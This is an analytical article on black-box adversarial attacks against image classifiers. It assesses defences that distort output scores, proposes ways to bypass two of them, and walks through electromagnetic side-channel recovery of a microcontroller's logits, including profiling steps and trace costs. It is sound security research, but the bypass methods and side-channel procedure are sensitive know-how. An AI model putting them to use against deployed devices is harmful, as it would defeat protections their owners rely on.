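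The value of m was drawn uniformly from one of two ranges, 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
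| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

When the factors vary widely, a random search can get stuck. If one answer happens to have an unusually small factor, its margin looks so good that later images rarely beat it, even when they are better. Extra queries then help little. In one CIFAR-10 test with the wider range of factors, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square Attack's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%.

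Many of the remaining successes came almost immediately, because Square Attack's random stripes can fool a network before the scores matter. When the budget was doubled to 0.1, the attack succeeded on 86.9% of ImageNet photographs despite the wider range and used an average of 28 queries.

Changing the scores can worsen calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. On a CIFAR-10 network, this error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. AAA lowered it to 2.2% because its calculation includes calibration.

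An attacker who knows about the random factor can send each image several times and average the answers. The paper tests this with Square Attack on CIFAR-10. With the narrower range, the attack succeeded 55.5% of the time with ten answers per image and 74.1% with 100. The paper acknowledges that enough repeated answers could remove the effect of the randomness, but argues that this would be expensive and easier to detect.

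An attack that the tests did not cover may need fewer queries than averaging. The defence multiplies every logit in an answer by the same factor, m, so the factor cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. For the cat photograph, (4.0 − 2.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) is 0.43 for any m. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the dog logit equals the cat logit, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin, with only one query per image. The attack requires at least three sufficiently precise scores, which the defence provides because it returns all the scaled logits. Until someone tests this attack, the published results against averaging are weak evidence that the defence would withstand an informed attacker.

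### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. Like AAA, it divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ. It then splits each interval into narrow strips and treats neighbouring strips differently. If a true margin m lies in the interval that starts at b, the defence displays one of two values:

upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b)

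lower value = b + hτ − h(m − b)

Here h is a constant between 0 and 1, not the attacker's step. In upper strips the displayed margin falls as the true margin falls, and in lower strips it rises. Fu and colleagues used τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide, which gives these values:

| True margin | Strip | Displayed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | Upper | 3.90 |
| 2.85 | Lower | 0.945 |
| 2.80 | Lower | 0.96 |
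| 2.70 | Upper | 3.69 |

An attacker who reaches a true margin of 2.85 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. Every better image with a true margin between 0 and 2.85 then looks worse, so the attack stalls unless a single change takes the margin below zero. An attacker who looks for higher margins instead gets stuck in a similar way in the upper strips.

For a randomised version of the defence, Fu and colleagues proved that an ordinary search almost never succeeds if it starts with a margin of at least τ and changes the margin only slightly at each step. For example, if each step changes the margin by less than 0.5, the search succeeds with a probability of at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%, even with unlimited queries. Square Attack often violates both conditions, because some images start with a margin below τ and its first changes are large.

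Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on three ImageNet networks with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried three modified attacks. The most successful used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum.

| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
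| RegNet-Y | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Reversing direction, which had worked against AAA, gave the attacker no real advantage here. But annealing is a poor test of the defence. It succeeded on only 41.9% of images against the undefended WideResNet-50, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary attack, so its 39.1% success rate against the defended network is due more to the weakness of annealing than to the defence.

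The formulas also appear to allow a direct attack. Within an interval, upper values are at least b + hτ and lower values are at most that. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula produced a displayed margin and solve it for the true one, without knowing where the strips are. With the settings above, 0.945 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.945) / 0.3 = 2.85. Keeping τ and h secret would make this harder, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could estimate them from queries. They rejected the randomised version for everyday use because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared, then follow the upper one.

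The defence leaves the label and accuracy unchanged, but it can badly distort confidence. If the scores are logits and only two classes matter, a true margin of 5.9 means a probability of 99.7%. The defence returns a margin of 0.03, or 50.7%, so a customer would mistake a nearly certain prediction for a guess.

### Gradient confusion

For each query, the Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, calculates the gradient of every logit with respect to the pixels and the direction in which an attacker would want to move. It then searches for new probabilities that would lead the attacker in a different direction, while limiting the total change to the probabilities and keeping the same top class. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, to save time. It contains no randomness, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

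Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% under an L∞ budget and from 87.8% to 4.2% under an L2 budget. The corresponding rates were 47.3% and 12.8% with Random Logit Scaling, and 43.4% and 9.8% with AAA. On the transformer ViT-B/16, gradient confusion reduced the L∞ rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

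It's not clear why the defence works so well. The direction implied by the altered scores differed from the true one by only 25 to 28 degrees on average along the path of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. A gradient attack could still make good progress in such a direction, since NES succeeds with estimates almost at right angles to the gradient. Javeri and colleagues argue that the errors build up in a random search. By their formula, a 28-degree difference leads to a wrong decision on about 16% of small random steps, which alone seems too little to stop the attack.

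Accuracy does not fall, but the defence changes the probabilities more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which is equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability from some classes to others. The sum was 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. Calculating the gradients also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

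Javeri and colleagues tested gradient confusion on ViT-B/16 against two attacks that try to adapt to a defence. The attack that averages ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images and the Pendulum attack on 30.1%, both below the unmodified attack's 33.8%. Averaging could not help because all ten answers are identical, and the Pendulum attack was designed against AAA, a different defence. Neither attack uses knowledge of gradient confusion, so the defence's resistance to an attack built for it remains untested.

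### Why label-only attacks still work

All three defences from 2026 keep the predicted label, which makes them attractive to customers but does not stop label-only attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* states that its defence is not effective against such attacks, and Fu and colleagues say that theirs neither helps nor harms. Gradient confusion must also have no effect on them, because a label-only attacker gets identical answers with and without it.

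This limits what the defences can achieve. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, for example, the label-only DPAttack would still fool a defended ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph within 1,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* justifies its focus on scores by saying label-only attacks need thousands of queries, but that is no longer true for this kind of target. The defences are more useful where attacks that use scores still need far fewer queries, as in targeted attacks or attacks with a small L2 budget.

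Noise that sometimes changes the label can hinder label-only attackers because it has the most effect near the decision boundary, where they search. Aithal and Li report that their method also works against these attacks. However, the noise occasionally causes wrong answers for legitimate users whose images lie near the same boundary.

None of these defences changes the logits the classifier computes, so an attacker who can measure those logits inside the device can ignore the distorted output.

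## Reading the logits from electromagnetic emissions

Coqueret and Sentieys, with Mathieu Carbone and Gabriel Zaid, recovered a digit classifier's hidden logits by using a nearby probe to measure electromagnetic emissions from the microcontroller that ran it. They wanted the logits for ZOO, but the same measurement would work for any attack that needs scores, even if the device returns no output.

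The technique comes from cryptography, where researchers have used physical measurements since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. A trace is their term for a recording of the signal during one run.

### Why emissions depend on data

A processor represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit moves a small amount of charge, and moving charge produces a magnetic field. An instruction that switches many bits therefore produces a slightly different field from one that switches few. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes electromagnetic signals as strongly correlated with this switching. A probe held close to the chip can pick up these signals.

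*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier et al., 2024) describes three common models of how the signal depends on the value being processed. In the Hamming-weight model, the signal is proportional to the number of bits equal to 1 in the value. In the Hamming-distance model, it is proportional to the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. In the stochastic model, each bit contributes a different amount. Every measurement also contains noise from the equipment and the rest of the chip.

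An 8-bit logit is a whole number from −128 to 127. In the code that Coqueret and Sentieys attacked, the processor copies each logit into a 32-bit register and fills the other 24 bits with the logit's sign bit, which is 1 for negative numbers.

| Logit | Stored bits | Number of 1s in the register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | 0 |
| 3 | 00000011 | 2 |
| 96 | 01100000 | 2 |
| −1 | 11111111 | 32 |
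| −128 | 10000000 | 25 |

Negative logits always have at least 25 ones and the others at most 7, so the sign should be easy to read. The exact value is harder to read because the Hamming weight sorts the 256 possible values into only 16 groups, the largest of which contain 35 values each. For example, 3 and 96 have the same Hamming weight, but their Hamming distances from the register's previous value can differ. If the register held 1, loading 3 changes one bit and loading 96 changes three.

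### Why the softmax is a good target

An attacker could instead try to extract the network's weights and then calculate the logits for any image, but this takes far more measurements. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations without noise, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten traces, while recovering the exact weights of even simple networks took more than 150,000. With realistic noise, extracting the first layer alone took more than ten million. A classifier with ten classes has only ten logits, and the attacker can read them without knowing the weights.

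The drawback of reading logits is that they change with every image, so the attacker has to measure the device again for every query. An attacker who has extracted the weights can stop measuring.

Most multi-class classifiers end in a softmax, which processes every logit regardless of the layers before it. The same attack can therefore work on networks with different architectures if they use the same softmax code on the same chip. Coqueret and Sentieys targeted the softmax in NNOM, an open-source library that converts trained networks into C code for microcontrollers.

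NNOM's softmax first searches for the largest logit. It starts with a running maximum of −257, below any possible 8-bit logit. At each step the processor loads the next logit and the running maximum, compares them, and updates the maximum if the logit is larger. The softmax then ignores every logit more than 8 below the maximum and normalises the rest.

To find the largest of three logits, 5, 20 and 3, the processor loads each in turn. It loads 5 again as the running maximum in the second comparison, and 20 again in the third, so a large logit can affect the emissions several times. The final probabilities for 5 and 3 would both be zero, because these logits are more than 8 below 20. By measuring the emissions during this search, an attacker could learn logits that could not be recovered even from the full list of output probabilities.

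### Profiling a copy of the device

A trace is just a list of measurements, and the attacker first has to learn how it depends on each logit. This is the purpose of profiling, which the attacker carries out on a copy of the device:

1. Obtain the same model of board and install a classifier on it using the same software library.
2. Run the classifier on random inputs. For each run, record a trace of the softmax and the true logits, which the attacker can read directly on this board.
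3. For each of the ten logits, fit a statistical model of how the trace depends on its value.

In a template attack, the standard form of this method, the model is a multivariate Gaussian distribution for each possible value y:

p(x | y) = exp[−½ (x − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (x − μ_y)] / √[(2π)^d det Σ_y]

Here x is a trace of d samples, and μ_y is the average of the profiling traces in which the logit was y. The covariance matrix Σ_y describes the noise at each sample and how it varies with the noise at other samples.

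Most samples in a trace reveal little about any one logit. To find the useful ones, attackers calculate a signal-to-noise ratio at each sample t:

SNR(t) = Var_y[μ_y(t)] / E_y[σ_y²(t)]

The numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio measures how much the average reading differs from one logit value to another. The denominator is the noise variance, averaged over the values. A ratio of 0.25 means the noise has twice the standard deviation of the signal. Each full trace had 31,000 samples. Coqueret and Sentieys set a threshold for each logit and kept only the samples above it.

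| Logit | Highest SNR | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.23 | 6,514 |
| 2nd | 0.22 | 8,840 |
| 3rd | 0.050 | 1,654 |
| 4th | 0.035 | 1,302 |
| 5th | 0.020 | 774 |
| 6th | 0.020 | 2,866 |
| 7th | 0.015 | 2,223 |
| 8th | 0.015 | 5,813 |
| 9th | 0.016 | 6,186 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 6,299 |

The search for the maximum probably explains why the ratio drops after the second logit. Updating the running maximum takes a few extra instructions. The first logit always causes an update, so the processor always loads the second at the same moment. Whether the second causes an update depends on the image, so the third and later logits load at slightly different times in different runs. These timing differences blur the signal at any fixed sample, but they don't explain why the ratio rises again for the tenth logit.

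Even the best sample for the seventh logit has noise about eight times as large as the signal, so no single sample is enough to recover the value. The attack has to combine thousands of samples from several traces.

### Making every logit value equally common

A trained classifier tends to give one class a high logit and the rest low ones. Profiling with ordinary images therefore produces few examples of high values, and the statistical model for rare values will be poor. Coqueret and Sentieys solved this by changing the softmax source code on the profiling copy so that its inputs took every value equally often. An attacker can do the same with any open-source library.

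Equal frequencies also matter for attacks that use a neural network instead of templates. A template gives the probability of a trace for a given value, p(x | y), while a neural network learns the probability of a value for a given trace, p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, adding up the logarithms of the network's outputs for n traces gives

Σ log p(y | x_i) = Σ log p(x_i | y) + n log p(y) − Σ log p(x_i)

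The last term is the same for every candidate, but the middle term counts the frequency of y in the profiling data n times. If one value were ten times as common as another, then with five traces this term would favour it by a factor of 100,000 before the measurements were taken into account. When all values are equally common, the middle term is also the same for every candidate, and both methods rank the candidates identically.

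### Recovering a logit from repeated runs

In the attack phase, the attacker sends one image to the target device n times and records n traces. For each logit, the attacker then chooses the value with the largest total log-likelihood:

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_i log p(x_i | y)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of the individual traces. Each run contains all ten logits, so the same n traces can be used for all of them.

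For example, suppose a logit can be only 3 or 4, and the attacker uses one sample from each trace. In profiling, the readings averaged 0.50 for a logit of 3 and 0.60 for a logit of 4, with a noise standard deviation of 0.10 for both. The table shows the log-likelihoods for three readings, omitting the constant term that is the same for both logit values.

| Reading | Logit is 3 | Logit is 4 |
|---|---|---|
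| 0.58 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| 0.52 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 0.62 | −0.72 | −0.02 |
| Total | −1.06 | −0.36 |

The second reading alone would suggest 3. Together, the three readings make 4 about twice as likely, and more traces would make the answer more certain.

Repeated runs reduce the noise, but the logit is the same in every run. An attack on a weight has the advantage that the attacker can vary the input. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian templates to recover one 32-bit weight from its products with different known inputs. These products have different Hamming weights, and the attack selects the weight that best fits all of them. It succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces.

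A logit provides no such variety. If the emissions revealed only its Hamming weight, an attacker could not distinguish 3 from 96, however many times the device processed the same image. But Coqueret and Sentieys recovered exact values, so their traces must have contained more information, perhaps because individual bits leaked differently or because the softmax used each logit in several operations.

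### The experiment

The target was an STM32F767 board with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor running at 216 MHz. The board ran a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on MNIST. The inputs, weights and intermediate values were 8-bit. The probe covered 30 MHz to 3 GHz and fed an amplifier and an oscilloscope.

Coqueret and Sentieys recorded 1.9 million profiling traces and 1,000 attack traces. At one byte per sample, the profiling traces would fill about 59 gigabytes. They give these trace counts for each logit but report 1.9 million requests in total, which suggests that they used the same runs for all ten logits.

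The researchers compared three ways of estimating the logits and repeated each attack ten times. For each logit, they counted an attack as successful only if it found the exact value.

| Method | Attack traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian templates | 11 | About 66% success on average; never recovered the tenth logit |
| Multinomial logistic regression | 10 | About 80% on average; recovered every logit at least once |
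| Neural network | 5 | Recovered all ten logits |

The templates recovered the fifth logit in eight traces but never recovered the tenth, although the tenth had a signal-to-noise ratio five times as high. The larger number of samples for the tenth may be the reason. The 1.9 million traces provide about 7,400 for each of the 256 possible values. The covariance matrix for the fifth logit has about 300,000 distinct entries to estimate from these traces, while the matrix for the tenth has nearly 20 million. For the second logit, which has 8,840 samples, 7,400 traces are too few to give an invertible matrix without further simplification. Coqueret and Sentieys suggest that more profiling traces or a different selection of samples could improve the templates.

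Multinomial logistic regression calculates a score for each of the 256 values as a weighted sum of the samples, then applies a softmax to the scores. It doesn't need a covariance matrix or assume that the noise is Gaussian. It did better on average but poorly on the fifth logit, the one the templates had recovered in eight traces.

The neural network added three hidden layers, with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 neurons, which let it use relationships between samples that a weighted sum would miss. For example, it can interpret a reading differently depending on an earlier one. This may help when the processor loads a logit at varying times.

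An average success rate can make the first two methods look more useful than they are, because the attacker needs several correct logits at once. If each of the ten logits had an independent 80% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 11% of the time. A wrong value may also be far off, since 3 and 96 can produce similar signals. This error could be much larger than the change in score that the attacker has to measure to estimate a gradient.

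The neural network's result is far stronger, but ten attacks are a small sample. Even if all 100 logits in those attacks were recovered correctly, the true success rate could still be about 97% per logit. At that rate, roughly one in four sets of ten logits would contain an error. Coqueret and Sentieys leave the effect of a wrong logit on the final attack to future work.

### What the attacker needs

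Besides physical access, the attacker needs to know which chip and which software library the target uses. The chip is easy to buy. The library may be harder to identify, and changes to its code or the compiler settings could change the emissions. Coqueret and Sentieys suggest that the attacker could be one of the hardware's designers or an insider at a company that hosts the network.

The attacker also needs to run the network several times on exactly the same pixels. This is easy if the device accepts image files. A device that uses its own camera would capture slightly different pixels each time, so the logits might change between runs.

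The measurements were easier than they would be on a finished product, partly because the experiment used a trigger around the softmax function, a signal that told the oscilloscope when to record. An attacker cannot normally add one to someone else's software. Coqueret and Sentieys argue that this isn't a serious obstacle, because the softmax produces a recognisable pattern in the trace. Work by Sanjaya and Mishra gives this some support. They found the end of each run by matching a known pattern in power traces from two slower chips, but they wanted to know whether an image had been in the training data, which doesn't require exact logits. At 216 MHz, an alignment error of one clock cycle is less than 5 nanoseconds, and nobody has tested how much alignment error logit extraction can tolerate.

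Second, they compiled the code without optimisation, so the processor fetches the running maximum from memory for every comparison, and each fetch gives the attacker another chance to measure it. An optimising compiler would probably keep the maximum in a register and load each logit only once during the search. This wouldn't remove the leak, because the processor would still have to load the logits, but the attacker might need more traces.

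### One board or two

The attacker is supposed to do the profiling on a copy of the target, because they cannot read the logits on the target itself. Coqueret and Sentieys use separate symbols for the copy and the target, but they describe only one STM32F767 board and do not say that they used a second. Fillo and colleagues state that they recorded their profiling and attack traces on the same physical board and reprogrammed it in between.

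Two boards of the same model differ slightly because of variation in chip manufacturing, and the attacker can't put the probe in exactly the same position over both. A statistical model fitted to one board may therefore do worse on another, especially when it relies on samples in which the noise is several times as large as the signal. If Coqueret and Sentieys used a single board, the figure of five traces is a best case, and a real attack on a second board could need more traces or fail.

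Even with a single board, conditions can change between recording sessions. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) list differences between sessions and changes in processor speed as obstacles to a real attack. They suggest profiling over several sessions and under different operating conditions. This could also help with logit extraction, but it would make the profiling phase even longer.

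### Later work on other chips and libraries

Coqueret and Sentieys expected their method to work with other libraries, since any unprotected code that handles logits should leak information about them. Nobody appears to have published a replication on another library or chip. In their survey of attacks on deep-learning hardware, Mohammadi and colleagues sort the information attackers extract into architecture, parameters and inputs, with no category for logits.

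In the closest later experiment, Alhalawani and colleagues attacked a small language model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, on a Raspberry Pi 5. This computer has a much faster processor than the STM32F767, and the model ran on llama.cpp, a library with optimised code. They trained a neural network to estimate the model's final hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, from a single electromagnetic trace. Multiplying this list by the public weights of the model's last layer gives logits for all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Unlike the attack on the softmax, this method requires those weights.

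The correct token had the highest of these logits in 94.3% of tests on the 50 words used for profiling. This is weaker evidence of logit recovery than it seems, because the prompts differed only in that word. Each word therefore always produced the same hidden state, and the network had only 50 to learn. On 25 unseen words, the best version ranked the correct token among the top 100 in 67% of tests but almost never among the top five. Such estimates can suggest the subject of a text, but they are far too rough to show how a small change to an input affects the logits.

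The same experiment suggests that Coqueret and Sentieys's method might need changes to work on a larger chip. Each trace had about 11 million samples, and networks given the raw samples identified the right word out of 50 in at most 7% of tests. When Alhalawani and colleagues converted the traces into spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, accuracy rose to 97.2%. They also used a trigger to align the traces and fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz.

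Researchers have also measured the output stage of networks built with X-Cube-AI, the chip manufacturer's library for STM32 boards. In *Cracking the AI Nut*, Wu, Wu and colleagues measured the power consumption of an STM32F407 during the search for the largest output, but recovered only the predicted class.

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) also used the STM32F767, but with X-Cube-AI. They used electromagnetic traces to tell whether individual neurons were active, and worked out the network's weights from this. A clustering algorithm could separate the traces into two groups, so they did not need a profiling copy. They identified a neuron's state correctly from a single trace 85.9% of the time, and a majority vote over seven traces would raise this above 99%. The experiment again used a trigger and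 code compiled without optimisation.

This shows that a second library on the same board leaks information about the values it processes, but one bit about a neuron is much easier to read than an 8-bit logit. X-Cube-AI also stored these values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have billions of possible values instead of 256, so an attacker could not profile each one separately. The last layer was the least accurate part of the copied network. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues suggest that reading the confidence scores through a side channel could improve that layer, but they did not try this because it would require a profiling device.

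## The complete attack on a microcontroller and its cost

A neural network that interpreted the measurements could recover ten logits from five traces. An attack such as ZOO needs a new set of logits for every image it tries, so the total number of traces depends mainly on the number of images. Coqueret and Sentieys combined logit recovery with ZOO to fool the digit classifier on their STM32F767 board, then compared the result with an attack that used a substitute model.

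### From recovered logits to an altered digit

After profiling, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Change the current image slightly and run the device n times on the changed version, recording a trace each time.
2. Recover the ten logits from the n traces.
3. Convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax.
4. Pass the probabilities to ZOO, which estimates slopes from them and updates the image.
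5. Stop when the predicted class changes or the iterations run out.

The third step is routine, and Coqueret and Sentieys used IBM's public *ZOO-Attack* code for it. The code requires probabilities as input, but ZOO takes their logarithms, so it again works with differences between logits. The attacker doesn't need any output from the device, because the largest recovered logit also gives the label.

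For the comparison, the researchers sent 10% of the MNIST training images to the board and used the labels it returned to train a substitute with the same architecture. They attacked the substitute with the Basic Iterative Method, which repeatedly changes every pixel value by a small step according to the sign of the true gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the board.

| Method | Transfer rate | Average L2 distortion | Requests |
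|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered logits and ZOO | 100% | 7.54 | 1,900,000 |
| Substitute network | 56.61% | 5.80 | 6,000 |

The transfer rate is the share of finished adversarial examples that fool the target. With ZOO it has to be 100%, because the attacker builds the examples on the target and counts one as finished only when the target misclassifies it. Coqueret and Sentieys acknowledge this and add that 10,000 iterations were sometimes too few to produce an example, but they don't report how often. The 100% rate therefore doesn't measure how many images an attacker could expect to alter successfully.

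The substitute attack also made smaller changes than ZOO did. Larger changes usually transfer better, so it would probably have exceeded 56.61% if its changes had been as large as ZOO's.

Adversarial examples can transfer far better when they are built on a better copy of the target. In their 2024 work, Coqueret and colleagues used a side channel to copy two networks. The copies' predictions matched the originals' on 88.4% and 93.2% of inputs, and adversarial examples built on the copies transferred at rates of 95.8% and 96.7%. The method also requires knowledge of the architecture. The rates aren't directly comparable with 56.61% because the networks were different.

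### Why the changes were so large

An L2 distortion of 7.54 is equivalent to turning 57 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image from black to white. When Chen and colleagues ran ZOO against an MNIST network on an ordinary computer, the average distortion was 1.50 for untargeted attacks and 1.99 for targeted ones, equivalent to about two and four pixels.

Coqueret and Sentieys suggest that the 8-bit input forces the changes to be larger. The more likely cause is the effect of rounding on the estimated slopes. ZOO's usual step of 0.0001 would be lost in the rounding, so the attacker has to use a larger and less accurate step. The researchers don't report the step they used. Rounding the image itself can't explain the larger changes, since rounding all 784 values to the nearest of 256 levels moves an image by at most 0.055 in L2 norm.

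Rounding inside the network causes similar trouble. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 networks that stored their weights and intermediate values in 1 to 4 bits. Their 4-bit network correctly classified 88% of ordinary images, 73% under ZOO and none under SPSA. When they quantised only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image.

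Bernhard and colleagues explain that a tiny change to one pixel often leaves every intermediate value in the same rounding interval, which gives a slope of zero. Occasionally the change pushes a value into the next interval, and the estimated slope becomes enormous. The board's 8-bit values are finer than 4-bit ones, so the effect should be weaker on the board, but it may explain why ZOO sometimes failed within 10,000 iterations. The effect doesn't fully explain the distortion, because the few examples ZOO found on the 2-bit and 3-bit networks needed smaller changes than those on the full-precision network.

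### How many traces one image takes

Coqueret and Sentieys give the cost of an attack as

C = O(n · m_adv)

where n is the number of traces needed to recover one set of logits and m_adv is the maximum number of ZOO iterations. The O means that the formula ignores constant factors. They then multiply the two numbers directly and give 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 traces as the worst case for one adversarial example.

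This would be right if each iteration used one query. But ZOO normally makes 256, two for each of 128 slopes, so the formula needs another factor, q, for the queries per iteration:

traces per image = n × q × m_adv

With q = 256 queries per iteration, the worst case is 5 × 256 × 10,000 = 12.8 million traces. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) also counts 256 queries per ZOO iteration. Coqueret and Sentieys don't say how many slopes they estimated per iteration, but even one per iteration would take 100,000 traces.

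Searching for ZOO's constant c can multiply the total again. The MNIST example in IBM's code runs nine searches, which raises the maximum to 115 million traces if each search uses all 10,000 iterations. Most attacks would stop well before that, because ZOO ends a search when the loss has not fallen for 100 iterations.

Measurements of ZOO on MNIST give a better idea of how many queries an attack typically needs, although they vary widely. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* reports an average of 107,264 queries for untargeted attacks and 128,768 for targeted ones. *GenAttack* (2018) reports a median of 2,118,222 for targeted attacks. Both used ZOO's published code, but running a different number of searches for c could explain much of the gap.

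The table converts these figures to traces and compares them with the 1.9 million traces for profiling. It also includes GenAttack and NP-Attack, two score-based attacks from the same papers that need fewer queries. NP-Attack searches the internal representation of a network that reconstructs images.

| Attack on MNIST | Queries per image | Traces per image | Images before attack traces equal profiling traces |
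|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, one query per iteration | 10,000 | 50,000 | 38 |
| ZOO, 256 queries per iteration | 2,560,000 | 12,800,000 | Less than 1 |
| ZOO, targeted median | 2,118,222 | 10,591,110 | Less than 1 |
| ZOO, untargeted average | 107,264 | 536,320 | 4 |
| NP-Attack, untargeted average | 1,226 | 6,130 | 310 |
| GenAttack, targeted median | 996 | 4,980 | 382 |

If the equipment recorded ten traces a second, profiling would take about 53 hours. An untargeted ZOO attack of average length would take another 15 hours per image, and one that used all 12.8 million traces would take 15 days. NP-Attack would take ten minutes. Replacing ZOO therefore saves far more time than improving the measurements, since recovering the logits from one trace instead of five would cut the attack time only by a factor of five. But the faster attacks make larger changes to the image. NP-Attack's average L2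 distortion was 3.09, compared with 1.12 for ZOO in the same tests.

The 1.9 million requests in the comparison with the substitute match the number of profiling traces, so they appear to exclude the requests made during the attacks. The 1,000 attack traces that Coqueret and Sentieys report would cover only 200 queries, fewer than one ordinary ZOO iteration uses. They must have recorded many more traces for the complete attack or obtained some of the logits in another way, but they don't say which, or how many images they attacked.

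They tested only MNIST and left more complex datasets to future work. ZOO's untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 averages 208,384 queries, which would require about a million traces per image. On ImageNet, the attacker would also have to recover 1,000 logits instead of ten. An ImageNet classifier is an unlikely target on this board, because a single 299 by 299 pixel colour image would fill about half of the board's 512 kilobytes of working memory.

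### The missing label-only baseline

Coqueret and Sentieys compared their method only with a substitute model, because they knew of no other method that needs neither scores nor internal values. They mention label-only attacks but leave that comparison to future work. The comparison matters because many devices that don't output scores still output the label, and getting a label takes one run of the device and no measuring equipment.

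*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) suggests what such a baseline might achieve. The table shows the median L2 distortion on an MNIST network after a given number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.98 |

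After 1,000 queries, even Boundary Attack had a smaller distortion than the 7.54 in the electromagnetic experiment. After 20,000, both attacks roughly matched the averages that Chen and colleagues obtained with ZOO and with full access to their network. The networks differ, and the one in the table did not use 8-bit arithmetic as the board does, so a test on the board could give worse results. The difference in distortion is still large enough to suggest that an attacker who can see the label should try a label-only attack first.

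If the device also hides the label, the attacker could read it from the traces, and Coqueret and Sentieys note that a label-only attack might still be possible. Occasional misreadings would then be a problem. *PopSkipJump* (2021) found that small amounts of noise in the answers were enough to break HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on MNIST, even with repeated queries. The paper's own attack, designed for noisy answers, performed just as well with noise and needed only a few more queries, so wrong labels need not rule out this approach.

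### How many images repay the profiling

Suppose that profiling takes P traces, a score-based attack takes S queries per image, and a label-only attack takes L. Each use of the score-based attack saves L − nS runs of the device, so profiling pays for itself after

N = P / (L − nS)

images. If L is smaller than nS, it never does. With n = 5, the label-only attack must need more than five times as many queries before the attacker saves anything.

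Current label-only attacks are usually better than that. On the CIFAR-10 network in the BlackboxBench comparison, the best of them needed 1.5 to 4 times as many queries as the best score-based attacks. At five traces per query, profiling would never save runs overall, no matter how many images were attacked. If one trace were enough, the targeted L∞ attack would save 1,982 − 490 = 1,492 runs per image, which would make up for the runs used in profiling after 1,274 images.

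The MNIST figures support the same conclusion for untargeted attacks. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, NP-Attack's 1,226 queries would take 6,130 traces. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change was already 0.167, so it had fooled the network within the 0.2 budget on at least half of the images.

The two approaches are closer for targeted attacks. NP-Attack's best average of 2,605 queries would take 13,025 traces, while HopSkipJump's median change was 0.211 after 5,000 queries and 0.175 after 20,000. If HopSkipJump needed all 20,000 queries, the attacker would save 6,975 runs per image and make up for the profiling runs after 273 images. But HopSkipJump's median change was already close to the budget after 5,000 queries, so it would probably need far fewer than 20,000, in which case the attacker would never make up for the profiling runs.

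The answer would have been different with the attacks of 2018. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, so the queries saved on a single image would have made up for those used in profiling, even at five traces per query.

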